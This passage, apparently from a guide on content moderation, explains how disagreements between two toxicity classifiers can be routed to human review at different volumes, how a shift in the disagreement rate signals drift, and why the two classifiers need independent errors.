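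The amount of human review depends on volume. The two classifiers disagree on 3% of texts, so a forum with 10,000 comments a day would have 300 to review, or two and a half hours of work at 30 seconds each. A pretraining filter run on a billion documents would produce 30 million disagreements, and people could check only a sample. In a chatbot, nobody can review an answer before the user sees it, so the internal classifier has to decide immediately and review can only improve later decisions.

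A rise in the disagreement rate can also signal a change elsewhere. If the internal classifier stays fixed and the rate jumps from 3% to 6%, either the outside classifier or the incoming text has changed, and rescoring the control set will help show which.

All of this requires two classifiers that make different mistakes. An internal classifier trained on the outside one's scores therefore pairs poorly with it, as Detoxify does with Perspective. Even two independent classifiers will both miss some harmful texts, like the 16 in the example, so people still need to read a random sample of what neither one flags.
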